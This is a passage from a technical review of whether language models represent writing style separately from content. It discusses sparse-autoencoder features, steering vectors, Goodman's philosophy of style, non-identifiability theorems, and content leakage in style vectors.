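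### Adjusting the level of feedback

In *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2025) tested more directly whether ordinary activations blend styles. They steered the feedback that Phi-3-mini, a small open model, writes about C++ programs toward the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. These levels differ only partly in style, since feedback that evaluates a program makes different claims from feedback that recalls a rule of syntax.

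Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas edited the model's queries rather than its main activations. In an attention layer, a token's query determines how much information the token receives from each earlier token. The layer has several attention heads, each with its own queries. They trained a separate SAE for each head at layer 15, which expands the head's 96-number query into 512 features.

They averaged the feature activations for each level k to get a typical point μₖ, and defined the probability that a new set of activations z belongs to that level as

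p(k | z) = exp(−‖z − μₖ‖) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − μⱼ‖)

where ‖z − μₖ‖ is the distance from z to the typical point. With only two levels, a point at distance 3 from the target and 1 from the other level would have a probability of about 0.12 of belonging to the target. Halfway between the two, the probability would be 0.5. To steer, they moved z in small steps, each in the direction that raised the target's probability fastest:

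z ← z + η ∇ log p(target | z)

Here η is the step size. They then converted the result back into a query. Moving straight to the target's typical point made the outputs too alike.

Applying the same procedure to the queries without an SAE often produced feedback that mixed levels, such as applying and evaluating. With sparse features, more of the feedback was at the intended level. SAEs trained with a penalty that seldom sets features to exactly zero also produced mixed feedback. These results support the idea that dense activations blend styles and that sparse features help separate them.

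More sparsity did not help further, though. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also tested how well the typical points could classify feedback by level. At layer 15, with 300 examples per level, accuracy was 43% with the weakest sparsity penalty and 37% with the strongest, compared with 17% for guessing. The weakest penalty also did best at the other two layers they tested. These results go against their claim that a stronger penalty generally improved the separation.

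Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all 3,000 items in the dataset and also judged the steered feedback, so the experiment shows that the feedback matched Claude's idea of each level, not a teacher's. The test programs did cover different topics from the training programs. SAEs on the main activations had no useful effect here, although Scalena and colleagues had steered successfully with SAEs on the outputs of whole layers. The location of the best features may therefore depend on the model or the task.

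### Features for literary techniques

In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) looked for features that a writing teacher would recognise. They used published SAEs with 131,072 features each, at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

Their main example is "show, don't tell", the advice to convey emotion through physical details instead of naming it. They wrote 60 scene prompts and had each model respond in three ways: freely, while avoiding clichés, and while showing rather than telling. They then looked for a feature that was much more active in the third condition than in the first, but not prominent in the second, and one stood out in each model. The second condition helps rule out features that merely respond to extra instructions or more careful prose.

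Adding Gemma's feature to a scene about a couple breaking up over dinner made the scene open with sounds ("The clink of silverware against bone china"). The man then pushed away his pasta untouched. The steered Llama scene is less convincing. It has more physical detail, including streetlamps and a corner table, but it still tells the reader how sad the scene is, with "a melancholy veil" and "the shadows of their hearts weighed heavy".

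The effect on Llama grew with the strength of the edit. At the highest strength tested, the story turned into academic prose with citations. The same feature also changed how Llama described itself. When Presa and de Oliveira asked the steered model about its inner experience, it generated the reply "my body is a story being read". A feature can evidently have more than one role, so its label may describe only its role in the situation where someone tested it.

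They also wrote 12 pairs of passages for each of two other techniques, defamiliarisation and free indirect discourse, with the same content in both passages of a pair. Defamiliarisation describes a familiar thing as if it were strange. Free indirect discourse gives a character's thoughts in the narrator's voice, without phrases such as "she thought". For example, "She looked at the clock. Late again. Of course he was" puts the woman's irritation into the narration.

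| Effect | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Show, don't tell | One feature | One feature |
| Defamiliarisation | One feature, specific in 7 of 10 tests | No feature reported |
| Free indirect discourse | No clean feature found | No feature reported |
| Joy | Two features together, 15 of 15 votes | One feature, 10 of 12 votes |
| Adoration | Three features together, 12 of 15 votes | Best single feature received 6 of 12 votes |

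The candidate features for free indirect discourse produced defamiliarisation instead. Presa and de Oliveira suggest that the technique is a matter of structure rather than vocabulary, because it depends partly on what the writer leaves out. No single word marks the absence of "she thought", and an SAE describes one token's activation at a time. But an activation can carry information about earlier text, so a suitable feature may still exist. The search was limited to twelve pairs and one layer per model.

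Joy and adoration come from a larger search covering 27 emotions. Most had a single feature that could produce them, often by making words such as "boring" or "calm" more likely. These features partly control what a scene is about, so they are weaker evidence about style.

In Llama, the recipe for joy combined a feature for excitement with one that Presa and de Oliveira describe as a reverent, grateful first-person voice. The recipe for adoration combined the same voice feature with a romance feature and the show-don't-tell feature. Without the show-don't-tell feature, the judges still gave adoration 12 of 15 votes, but their votes for joy rose from 3 to 8. This is the study's best evidence that a feature for manner can combine with features for emotion.

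Other combinations of features may work too. Presa and de Oliveira tried five combinations for each of the two emotions, based on their own sense of how the emotions work, and kept the best. They also found single features that could produce joy in Llama when they changed the question they asked the judges. Whether an emotion needs several features therefore depends on the model and on how strictly the judges score the text.

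Five language models judged the outputs, and an output counted as showing an emotion if at least three agreed. Most tests used two to seven random seeds. No people checked the verdicts, which matters because when Presa and de Oliveira steered with a randomly chosen feature as a control, the judges classified six of seven outputs as expressing confusion because the text was incoherent. The only evidence for "show, don't tell" is sample outputs.

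### Features in a model that writes books

In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) searched for features without choosing the techniques in advance. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 public-domain books and detailed plans for each, then trained an SAE with 82,944 features on the model's activations.

A language model read 3,600 samples of the book-writing model's output and proposed labels for recurring patterns, leaving 1,632 labels after merging. Zierstek and colleagues used these labels to find candidate features, then had a language model rename each feature based on the passages where it was active. Next, they tested whether each feature affected the choice between a word that fitted its new name and one that did not, such as "conflict" and "peace". Finally, they checked each feature's activity token by token and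 rejected those that mostly responded to formatting.

They kept six "mechanisms". The support score is the average fall in the log-odds of the fitting word when the feature is removed:

| Mechanism | Tests | Tests with the expected effect | Support score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conflict | 24 | 79% | 0.847 |
| Immediate threat | 24 | 83% | 0.527 |
| Investigation of a hidden truth | 32 | 62% | 0.142 |
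| Survival at a cost | 64 | 61% | 0.138 |
| Secret or uncanny discovery | 32 | 44% | 0.018 |
| Explanatory prose about the plot and its world | 216 | 53% | 0.016 |

A score of 0.847 means that the feature multiplies the odds of the fitting word by about 2.3, while a score of 0.016 means it changes them by less than 2%. The strong features mostly concern what happens in a story. They may contribute to genre, since thrillers tend to open with danger, but "conflict" and "peace" also differ in meaning. The last mechanism, a group of related features, comes closest to a manner of writing, but its effect on the tested words is hardly better than chance.

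This may reflect the search method more than the model. The plans included notes on each book's style, such as its tense, diction and punctuation, but none of the six mechanisms corresponds to any of these. Choosing between "danger" and "comfort" would not reveal a feature for long sentences. The experiment also measured only the next word, so we can't tell from it whether readers would notice a change in a finished chapter.

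### Would another dictionary have the same features?

Two SAEs can learn different dictionaries from the same activations, because training starts from random values and several dictionaries may reconstruct the activations about equally well. Suppose one dictionary has separate features for long sentences, (1, 0), and Latinate words, (0, 1), while another has a single feature for formal prose, (1, 1). The activation (2, 2) is two units of each feature in the first dictionary and two units of the single feature in the second. If long sentences and Latinate words always occurred together in the training texts, it would be impossible to tell from the activations alone which dictionary was right. Training for sparsity would favour the single feature, but only because the writers of those texts happened to use the two together.

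Published SAEs show related problems. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found several features for the same initial letter in Gemma 2 2B. For example, some promoted many short tokens beginning with "b", while others promoted longer tokens beginning with "br". They also warn that when features are often active together, an SAE may learn directions that cover the right space without matching the model's own directions.

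This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to count or name the parts of a style. The 40 features in the translation experiment belong to a particular dictionary, and Scalena and colleagues chose the number 40. Steering may be less affected. In the example above, adding two units of each separate feature changes the activation by (2, 2), and so does adding two units of the combined feature. To check this, researchers could repeat the translation experiment with an SAE trained from another random start and compare the total edits rather than the lists of features.

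Even within one dictionary, the set of active features can change more than the meaning seems to. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect the features for "shovel" to stay active while the adjective adds some more. They built 200 sequences of this kind, adding up to five adjectives to each noun, and calculated the share of the noun's original features that switched off:

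lost share = (original features no longer active) / (all original features)

If "shovel" activated 50 features on its own and 15 of them switched off when it followed "yellow", the lost share would be 30%. The actual share was typically between 20% and 60%, and it rose with the number of adjectives. The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, but Bolik and colleagues saw broadly similar patterns in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

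Some SAEs can keep only a fixed number of features active, so a new feature has to displace an old one. This can't fully explain the losses, because SAEs without a fixed limit also lost features. In the middle layers of the small model, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer. At the noun, most of the lost features had scores close to zero rather than strongly negative. The information may therefore have weakened or moved elsewhere in the model without disappearing.

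Rewriting a sentence in another style usually changes far more than one adjective, so a list of active features is an unreliable description of the sentence's style. This problem affects contrastive steering less, because the method averages over 20 examples and can raise a feature that is inactive in the new text. However, Bolik and colleagues tested nouns rather than tone or formality, and style features may be either more or less stable than noun features.

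### Can sparse features represent a lasting tone?

A formal letter is formal throughout, so a feature for formality would probably be active at nearly every token. But SAE training favours features that are rarely active, which could make SAEs better at finding exclamation marks than at finding an overall tone.

The objection conflates how often a feature is active within a text with how often it is active across the whole collection. Suppose that legal prose makes up 3% of the tokens used to train an SAE. A feature that is active at every token of legal prose, and nowhere else, is active on only 3% of all tokens, so it is still sparse. The objection is stronger for properties that every text has to some degree, such as formality.

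SAEs can learn features that are active much more often, even though their training favors sparsity. Sun and colleagues studied "dense" features, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether these were artifacts of training, they removed the dense features' directions from activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features than the original. Removing the same number of non-dense directions didn't have this effect, so dense features seem to reflect something real in the activations.

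Many of the dense features also came in pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions. A feature's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent both directions along a line. A scale from informal to formal would fit this arrangement well, and the sparse-feature view would then be hard to tell apart from the single-direction view.

However, Sun and colleagues didn't find such a pair for tone. Their categories include position in a sentence or paragraph, the difference between content words and other words, the first letter of the next token, and the model's uncertainty about what comes next. They could explain fewer than half of the dense features and didn't test for tone specifically, so a feature for tone may be among the unexplained ones.

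"Context-binding" features stay active over long stretches of text, as we would expect of features for tone, but their meaning depends on the text. In one passage, a pair of these features seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair seemed to distinguish healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered with such pairs and had a language model compare the continuations with examples of what each feature had responded to. For the most effective pairs, the judging model found the match unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other passages.

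Perhaps models track tone in a similar way, with a feature that marks the tone of the current passage but doesn't mean "formal" in every text. Such a feature would be persistent and useful to the model, but an experimenter could not rely on it to make a new text formal. This is speculation, because the examples Sun and colleagues describe concern topics and entities.

Steering experiments can't easily settle the question, because the experimenter usually applies the edit at every new token. Presa and de Oliveira's show-don't-tell feature could affect a whole scene even if it is normally active at only a few words. A better test would be to compare formal and informal versions of long texts and look for features that, on many topics, stay active throughout one version and inactive throughout the other.

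## The view that style cannot be cleanly separated from content

A style vector or a set of SAE features is useful for text style transfer only if it changes how the model says something without changing what it says. Some researchers doubt that models keep the two separate. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) reports that editing activations for style made answers less truthful, and attributes this to entanglement between style and truth. It proposes editing the two in separate subspaces, so the entanglement may be only partial. In research on identifying authors, *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) calls it an open question whether style and content can be disentangled.

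The general case against separating style from content draws on an argument from the philosophy of art, a theorem about unlabelled data, and the record of style-transfer systems from the late 2010s. The philosophical argument is about texts, so it applies regardless of what happens inside a model. The theorem and the style-transfer systems concern what a network can learn.

### When what is said is part of the style

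Goodman (1975), in *The Status of Style*, objects to the usual definition of style as how something is said, because some differences of style consist entirely of differences in what is said. He imagines two historians of the same period, one who writes in terms of military conflicts and one who writes in terms of social changes. Their prose might be alike in vocabulary and sentence structure, but he thinks they differ in literary style as much as if they had used different wording. The same goes for two biographers of one person, one of whom stresses the public career and the other the private life.

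Goodman resolves this apparent contradiction by describing the subject more broadly. Renaissance battles and Renaissance arts are different subjects, but writing about one or the other is also a choice between two ways of writing about the Renaissance. Whether the battles count as content or manner therefore depends on how the reader defines the topic.

Goodman defines style as those features of what a work says, expresses or exemplifies that are characteristic of an author, period, place or school. A style works like a signature, but not everything that identifies an author is part of the style. For example, an unusually high share of a novelist's sentences might have a second word that begins with a consonant. Goodman denies that this is a feature of style, because the novels don't exemplify it as they exemplify a rhythm. An authorship classifier could still use it, so a high score from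 such a classifier doesn't guarantee that a language model has reproduced a style in Goodman's sense.

If Goodman is right, some features belong to both style and content, and any edit to them would change both. How much this matters depends on the feature.

Sentiment can be expressed through style or content. Goodman's example is two reports of a walk in the rain, one glum and one gleeful. A writer can convey glee through rhythm and exclamation marks while reporting the same facts, or can add the claim that the walk was wonderful. Only the glee conveyed through rhythm and punctuation is separable from content, and Yelp star ratings mostly reflect sentiment stated as a claim.

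Whether irony counts as style or content depends on how content is defined. Someone caught in a downpour might say "awful weather" or "lovely weather" and mean the same thing. The two remarks differ in style if content is what the speaker means, but they contradict each other if content is what the words literally say. Under either definition, "lovely weather" is ironic here only because it's raining, so a model can't make a remark ironic without taking the facts into account. A vector for irony might still exist, but later layers would have to determine which claim to reverse.

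Technical terms are often more specific than everyday ones, so making a text more technical can require facts that the source doesn't give, and making it plainer can lose detail. Replacing "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction" changes only the register, because both terms name the same event. But replacing "chest pain" with "angina" adds a diagnosis, because angina is pain caused by a poor blood supply to the heart.

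Many readers would consider bullfighting part of Hemingway's style. Including a bullfight could therefore help a model write a new story in his style (stylised generation). Adding one while rewriting a complaint about a late train in his style (text style transfer) would be an error, because it would change the content of the complaint.

Goodman himself gives the best reply. He doubts that any two expressions mean exactly the same thing, but he thinks the distinction between style and content requires only that each can vary without the other. The military historian in his example can write about two periods in the same style, and writers often say nearly the same thing in very different ways.

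*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) lets the user define content for each application as whatever an edit must not change, and treats everything else as style. For example, a lecturer who wants a more appealing course description can keep the subject and prerequisites fixed and let the wording change. We can then test whether an edit respects that division, but success with one division is weak evidence of success with another.

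Goodman's argument is therefore convincing for verdicts and favourite subjects, and has little force against formality.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Much research on representation learning hoped that a network could discover the separate factors behind its data, such as the shape and colour of an object in a picture, without anyone labelling them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general. The theorem assumes that two or more independent factors, z, generate each observation. For any such factors there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f with two properties:

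- The new factors f(z) have exactly the same probability distribution as the old ones.
- Changing any one of the old factors changes every one of the new factors, almost everywhere.

Because f is one-to-one, a process based on the new factors can generate exactly the same data as a process based on the old ones. No method can determine from the data alone which process produced it. A representation that separates the factors in one set must mix those in the other.

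Rotating two axes shows why. Suppose that every text has a content score c, which is high for texts about careers and low for texts about hobbies, and a style score s, which is high for formal texts. The scores are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Plotted on a chart, thousands of texts form a round cloud. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (c + s)/√2

v = (c − s)/√2

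The new scores also follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for scores like these means that they are independent too. The cloud fits both pairs of axes equally well, but the two pairs describe the same texts differently:

| Text | c | s | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, about a career | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Informal, about a career | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |

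These texts have the same content and differ in style on the original axes, but they differ in both factors on the rotated axes. A network that learned u and v would lose no information, since c and s can be calculated from them, but neither of its factors would be style.

Locatello and colleagues point out that the theorem also covers clouds that are not round. If both scores were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the cloud would be a square, and a rotation alone would show. But one can stretch each axis until the square becomes a round cloud, rotate it, and then squeeze it back into a square.

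The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, but real data may have structure that favours one answer, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges. For example, an older result shows that if independent factors simply add up and don't follow bell curves, their axes can be recovered. Stretching and squeezing are no longer allowed, and the corners of the square show its orientation. This matters for language models because the single-direction view assumes that style and content add up. If they do, the theorem is less of an obstacle to separating them.

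Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. The result is only a loose guide to language models, because these were small networks trained on simple pictures. Language models' training text may also contain natural contrast pairs, such as the same news story in a tabloid and a broadsheet.

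### What labels and contrast pairs add

Labels make it possible to choose between the two sets of axes. If someone marks each text in the cloud as formal (s above 0) or informal (s below 0), the two groups have the same mix of content here because c and s are independent. The difference between their averages is about (0, 1.6) on the original axes, so it points along the style axis, which could not be identified from the unlabelled cloud.

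Contrast pairs can serve the same purpose. The two texts about careers are one such pair. Anyone who knows that they share their content can rule out u as the content score, since u falls from 1.41 to 0. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. Under certain conditions, pairs that share their content are enough to recover it, up to a one-to-one relabelling, even if the style depends on the content. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) shows that, under technical assumptions, pairs that share some factors are enough to recover the factors, even if nobody knows which ones are shared. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) analyse what labels, matched pairs and rankings can and cannot guarantee in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*.

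Von Kügelgen and colleagues, though, define "content" in their theory as whatever stays the same within each pair, and "style" as whatever differs.

Pairs that share content also leave the style score partly undetermined. Take the score t = s + 0.5c. Between the formal and informal texts about careers, t falls from 1.5 to −0.5, the same drop of 2 as in s, so we can't use this pair to choose between the two scores. To rule out t, we need pairs that share their style and differ in content. For example, a formal text about a hobby (s = 1, c = −1) has a t of 0.5, while the equally formal text about a career has a t of 1.5.

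This gap is more serious for probes and style embeddings, which have to measure style in a text, than for steering vectors. If content and style combine additively, subtracting the representations of two paired texts cancels the content they share, so an experimenter could have a good direction for changing style but a poor one for measuring it.

Wibisono and Wang prove that the two kinds of pairs together are enough. They split a text's embedding into a content part and a style part, and require that

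- texts with the same content have the same content part;
- texts with the same style have the same style part;
- the two parts together reproduce the original embedding.

If content and style are independent in the data and all three conditions hold exactly, the separation is perfect, again up to a one-to-one relabelling.

They tested the method on simple invented reviews that each praised or criticised a food or a drink, and counted the sentiment as style. Two tools for scoring style, StyleDistance and an embedding by Wegmann and colleagues, still revealed whether a review was about food or drink, with 97% and 96% accuracy. The style part of the new method did so with 52% accuracy, close to guessing, and still identified the sentiment every time.

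The same approach failed on 20,000 real news headlines. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the pairs, under instructions to keep each headline's style by preserving its "grammatical skeleton". As a result, the method learned grammar rather than style in any broader sense, and its rewrites were often nonsense. A headline about West Australians boasting of their abundant lettuce became "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians". The failure shows that getting around the theorem depends heavily on the quality of the pairs. It doesn't show that style and content are inseparable in headlines, because these pairs didn't represent style properly.

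Good pairs may still fail to identify a unique steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that a small change v in the activations changes the next-token scores by roughly Jv, where J is a matrix. If Jv₀ = 0 for another vector v₀, then v + v₀ has roughly the same effect as v. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, including formality and sentiment, and found that adding a random direction at right angles to the steering vector made little difference to classifier scores. For formality, they also compared the difference of averages with a vector from PCA. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of at most 0.20, but their effects differed by only 0.14 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.23 in Llama.

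This comparison is weaker than it looks, because two vectors would also get similar scores if neither had much effect. The result agrees with Popp and colleagues' finding that unrelated vectors can work equally well for an author's style. But it concerns how many vectors can change a style, and a model could have many such vectors without any of them affecting content.

### Systems that tried to remove style

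Before language models could rewrite text on request, researchers built separate networks for text style transfer. In the typical system of 2017 to 2019, an encoder turned a sentence into a code, and a decoder turned the code and a style label back into a sentence. Researchers changed the style by keeping the code and switching the label. This seemed to require a code with no trace of the old style, so they trained an adversary network to predict the style from the code while training the encoder to make those predictions fail.

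Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, checked whether the style had really gone. They trained a system of this kind on reviews, with sentiment as the style. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, built in the same way as the adversary, on its codes:

| Weight on fooling the adversary | Adversary's accuracy | New classifier's accuracy |
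|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |

At the highest weight, the adversary did barely better than chance, but the new classifier still identified the sentiment in 85% of cases. The encoder had apparently learned to make the sentiment hard to detect for that one adversary, which had to keep adjusting as the codes changed, without removing the information.

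Subramanian and colleagues then built a system that did not try to remove sentiment from the code, its internal representation of a review. During training, the system rewrote a review with different attributes, such as the opposite sentiment, and then had to recover the original from its rewrite. The decoder learned to overwrite the old sentiment even though the code still contained it. On full Yelp reviews, a classifier labeled 87% of the rewrites as having the intended sentiment. Adding an adversary to remove sentiment from the code left this at 86% and lowered the overlap in wording with the source from 54.5 to 45.5 on a scale of 100. People preferred the system's rewrites to an earlier method's by 54% to 21%, with the rest undecided.

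That earlier method, from *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018), had outperformed the adversarial systems by deleting the words most typical of the old style. *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation* (2019) went further and edited a code that openly mixed style and content, moving it in the direction that most strongly activated a style classifier. Steering now works in a similar way.

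These results show only that the code carries information about sentiment, though they are often taken as evidence that style and content can't be separated. Reviews that differ in sentiment also differ in what they describe. A code that recorded only the content of "the soup was cold and we waited an hour" would still reveal the sentiment, so a classifier could succeed even if the code stored none of that information as style. The networks were also small by present standards and learned everything from the reviews.

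In practice, the rewrites changed facts along with tone. One social media user wrote about sitting by the Christmas tree and watching *Star Wars* after cooking dinner. When the system changed the tone from relaxed to annoyed, the user was sitting by the computer and watching *The Voice* for the second time that night. When it changed another text from annoyed to relaxed, a speeding ticket became a haircut and a foot massage. Subramanian and colleagues defined content as anything that does not depend on the chosen attributes, which makes such changes hard to classify as errors. By the stricter standard of keeping a text's facts, the system controlled tone but did not separate it from content.

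### Looking for style in a model's own variation

A recent study of language models approaches the problem from the other side, and looks for style without specifying any style in advance. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) begin with a single prompt, such as a request to announce a successful project launch, and take these steps:

1. The model writes 30 answers, with enough randomness that they differ.
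2. For each answer, they average the activations at the second-to-last layer over all of its tokens.
3. PCA finds the two directions along which the 30 averages vary most.
4. They steer the model both ways along each direction, which gives two contrasting answers.
5. Another model, Llama-3-8B, reads the two answers and names the main stylistic difference in one word.

With 20 prompts, this produced 40 labels. Separately, eight people read the same prompts and listed the stylistic controls they would like for each, which gave 245 distinct requests. A label counted as correct if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.65 with a request's embedding.

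On Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the labels matched a request, averaged over nine runs. On DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% did. DeepSeek's leading directions mostly reflected structure and formatting, which Mallavarapu and Gu call "structural entanglement". They also applied PCA to embeddings of the answers rather than the model's activations. This method scored 38.4% and mainly found differences in length and vocabulary. In a second test, people compared the steered answers with their labels and rated the label mostly or highly accurate 75.6% of the time.

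The matching threshold has a large effect on these figures. Mallavarapu and Gu chose 0.65 so that near-synonyms would count, such as "sarcasm" and "snarkiness", which score about 0.68. For one run on Qwen3.5-4B, they report what other thresholds would have given:

| Similarity required | Labels that match, out of 40 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 32 | 80% |
| 0.65 | 25 | 62.5% |
| 0.75 | 19 | 47.5% |
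| 0.85 | 14 | 35% |
| 1.00 (same label) | 10 | 25% |

Precision falls steadily, with no natural place to set the threshold. A label can also match by chance, because eight people who each name about four controls produce around 31 requests per prompt, and somebody is likely to ask for formality whatever the prompt is. Mallavarapu and Gu could have estimated the effect of chance by comparing each prompt's labels with the requests for a different prompt, but they report no such comparison. The gap between Qwen and DeepSeek is more informative than either figure alone, since the threshold was the same for both.

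The text-only comparison is less fair. An outside embedding cannot be used to steer the model, so the judge presumably had to label ordinary answers rather than exaggerated ones. The embedding was also designed to capture meaning, and a style embedding would have been a harder baseline to beat.

Even if we accept the labels, a direction with high variance isn't necessarily a separable style. Suppose that a model's answers vary in layout along two directions, with variances of 9 and 6, and in formality along a third, with a variance of 4. All three are at right angles, so an experimenter could change the formality without changing the layout. But PCA would return the two layout directions first, and an experimenter who examined only those would miss formality. Mallavarapu and Gu accept that DeepSeek's stylistic variation may likewise lie in directions they did not examine, in which case "entanglement"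 is the wrong word for what they found.

The opposite mistake is possible with Qwen. Suppose formality and the number of factual claims each have a variance of 1, and formal answers tend to make more claims, with a correlation of 0.5. The leading direction is then an equal mixture of the two, with a variance of 1.5. Steering along it would change both, but the judge could still label it "formality", because it was instructed to name a style and not mention the subject matter. PCA always returns directions at right angles to each other, so the right angles aren't evidence that it has separated style from content either.

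The published example of a formality direction seems to mix formality with boasting. At the informal end, the announcement opens with "Hey Team!" and thanks everyone for their hard work. At the formal end, it opens with "Greetings esteemed colleagues" and claims "unparalleled excellence" and "meticulous planning".

All 30 answers respond to the same prompt, so their topic is largely constant, and the method finds separate directions for each prompt. The experiment therefore can't show whether Qwen has one formality direction that works for both project launches and thunderstorms. Mallavarapu and Gu could test this by using the direction from one prompt to rewrite texts on other topics and checking whether the facts stay the same.

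## Does subtracting one set of texts from another remove the content?

Konen and colleagues asked Alpaca-7B what a day was like for a typical family in 1980, and steered the answer with the positive vector from Yelp restaurant reviews (λ = 1.2). The answer was mostly about meals: a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a dinner with "a great variety of flavours". The prompt had not mentioned meals, but the Yelp vectors often seemed to shift answers towards food.

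This is an example of content leakage, in which the topic of the example texts gets into a style vector and then into the output. The leakage is surprising because the positive and negative texts were all restaurant reviews. If a text's representation is just the sum of its content and its style, subtracting one group from the other should cancel whatever they have in common, most obviously food.

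With only two classes, the negative vector is the positive one with its sign reversed, so if the positive vector pushes towards food, the negative one pushes away from it. The positive vacation answer, about a beach trip, mentioned delicious food, and the published part of the negative answer did not. Two answers are weak evidence, but they suggest that the vector links food with praise in particular.

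### Unequal topics or interaction?

This could happen in at least two ways. First, the groups may differ in topic. Happy customers may write about the dishes, while unhappy ones write about slow service, rude staff and the bill. Second, style and content may interact, so that the model represents praise of food differently from praise of anything else. The word "delicious", for example, both expresses praise and refers to food. Konen and colleagues did not test one explanation against the other.

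In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, writing about food adds (4, 0), writing about travel adds (0, 0), and tone adds (0, 1) or (0, −1). When the topics are balanced, the style vector is (0, 2).

| | Average of positive texts | Average of negative texts | Style vector | Cosine with the style axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal topics: 90% of positive and 10% of negative texts are about food | (3.6, 1) | (0.4, −1) | (3.2, 2) | 0.53 |
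| Interaction: all texts are about food, and praise of food adds a further (1, 0) | (5, 1) | (4, −1) | (1, 2) | 0.89 |

Adding the first vector to the activation for a complaint about travel, (0, −1), gives (3.2, 1). The tone is now positive, but the activation has also moved 80% of the way from travel to food. Adding the second vector instead gives (1, 1), which is a quarter of the way to food. A smaller λ would not help in either case, because it would shrink the changes in topic and tone by the same proportion.

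Balancing the topics completely repairs the first vector but can't repair the second, because the topics there are already balanced. Adding travel reviews would only reduce the problem. If half of each group were about travel, the vector would be (0.5, 2), the average of the correct vectors for food, (1, 2), and travel, (0, 2).

An experimenter could tell the explanations apart by calculating the vector from texts on a single topic. Praise and complaints about food alone will give (0, 2) if unequal topics are the cause, but still (1, 2) if there is an interaction. With real reviews, this would mean comparing praise and complaints about the same dish.

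*Everyone Was Right* (2026) measures interaction for single words. It splits a word's activation into a part shared by its class, a part specific to the item, and an interaction between the two. The measure of interaction never exceeded 0.009 at layer 0, but it rose to between 0.05 and 0.24 in deeper layers, depending on the model and category. The interaction also overlapped in direction with the other two parts, like the extra (1, 0) in the example, which points along the food axis. Tone and topic may behave differently from single words, but Konen and colleagues steered at layers 18 to 20, far from layer 0, where the interaction was close to zero.

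Both explanations may be partly right. The Shakespearean answer's mention of the Lord, for one, is hard to blame on unequal topics.

### Deleting a known topic

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) took ten concepts from the AxBench benchmark and sorted the instructions into five topic groups. They then built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one deliberately skewed so that about 90% of its examples came from a single group. Their basic vector was the average for the target concept minus the average across all the concepts.

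With the skewed data, this vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction of the planted topic. By coincidence, that is also the similarity between (3.2, 2) and the food axis. The steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. They then deleted the topic from the vector v:

v − (u·v)u

Here u is the topic's direction, scaled to length 1. In the example, u is (1, 0) and u·v is 3.2, so the deletion turns (3.2, 2) into (0, 2). In the experiment, this deletion brought the score back up to 0.583. The paper's own method, which doesn't need topic labels, reached 0.543 by keeping only the directions in which activations vary more for the target concept than for the other concepts. The experiment didn't test style, but it is clear evidence that unequal topics can ruin a vector and that the damage is sometimes reversible.

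Deletion works best if topic and style are at right angles. Suppose the food direction is (0.8, 0.6), so that writing about food also makes a text look more positive. Deleting it from a perfect style vector, (0, 2), leaves (−0.96, 1.28), which loses 36% of the change in tone. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* makes the same right-angle assumption about mathematical reasoning. In that paper, deleting the content of the questions added only 0.8 to the score already achieved by choosing better examples.

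Some imbalances between the sets of texts cannot be corrected. Wibisono and Wang give the example of a collection in which all the praise is about food and all the complaints are about drinks, so it is impossible to tell from the texts alone which part of the difference is tone. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, answer format and task framing as differences besides topic that a steering vector may pick up.

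### Pairing each text with a neutral version

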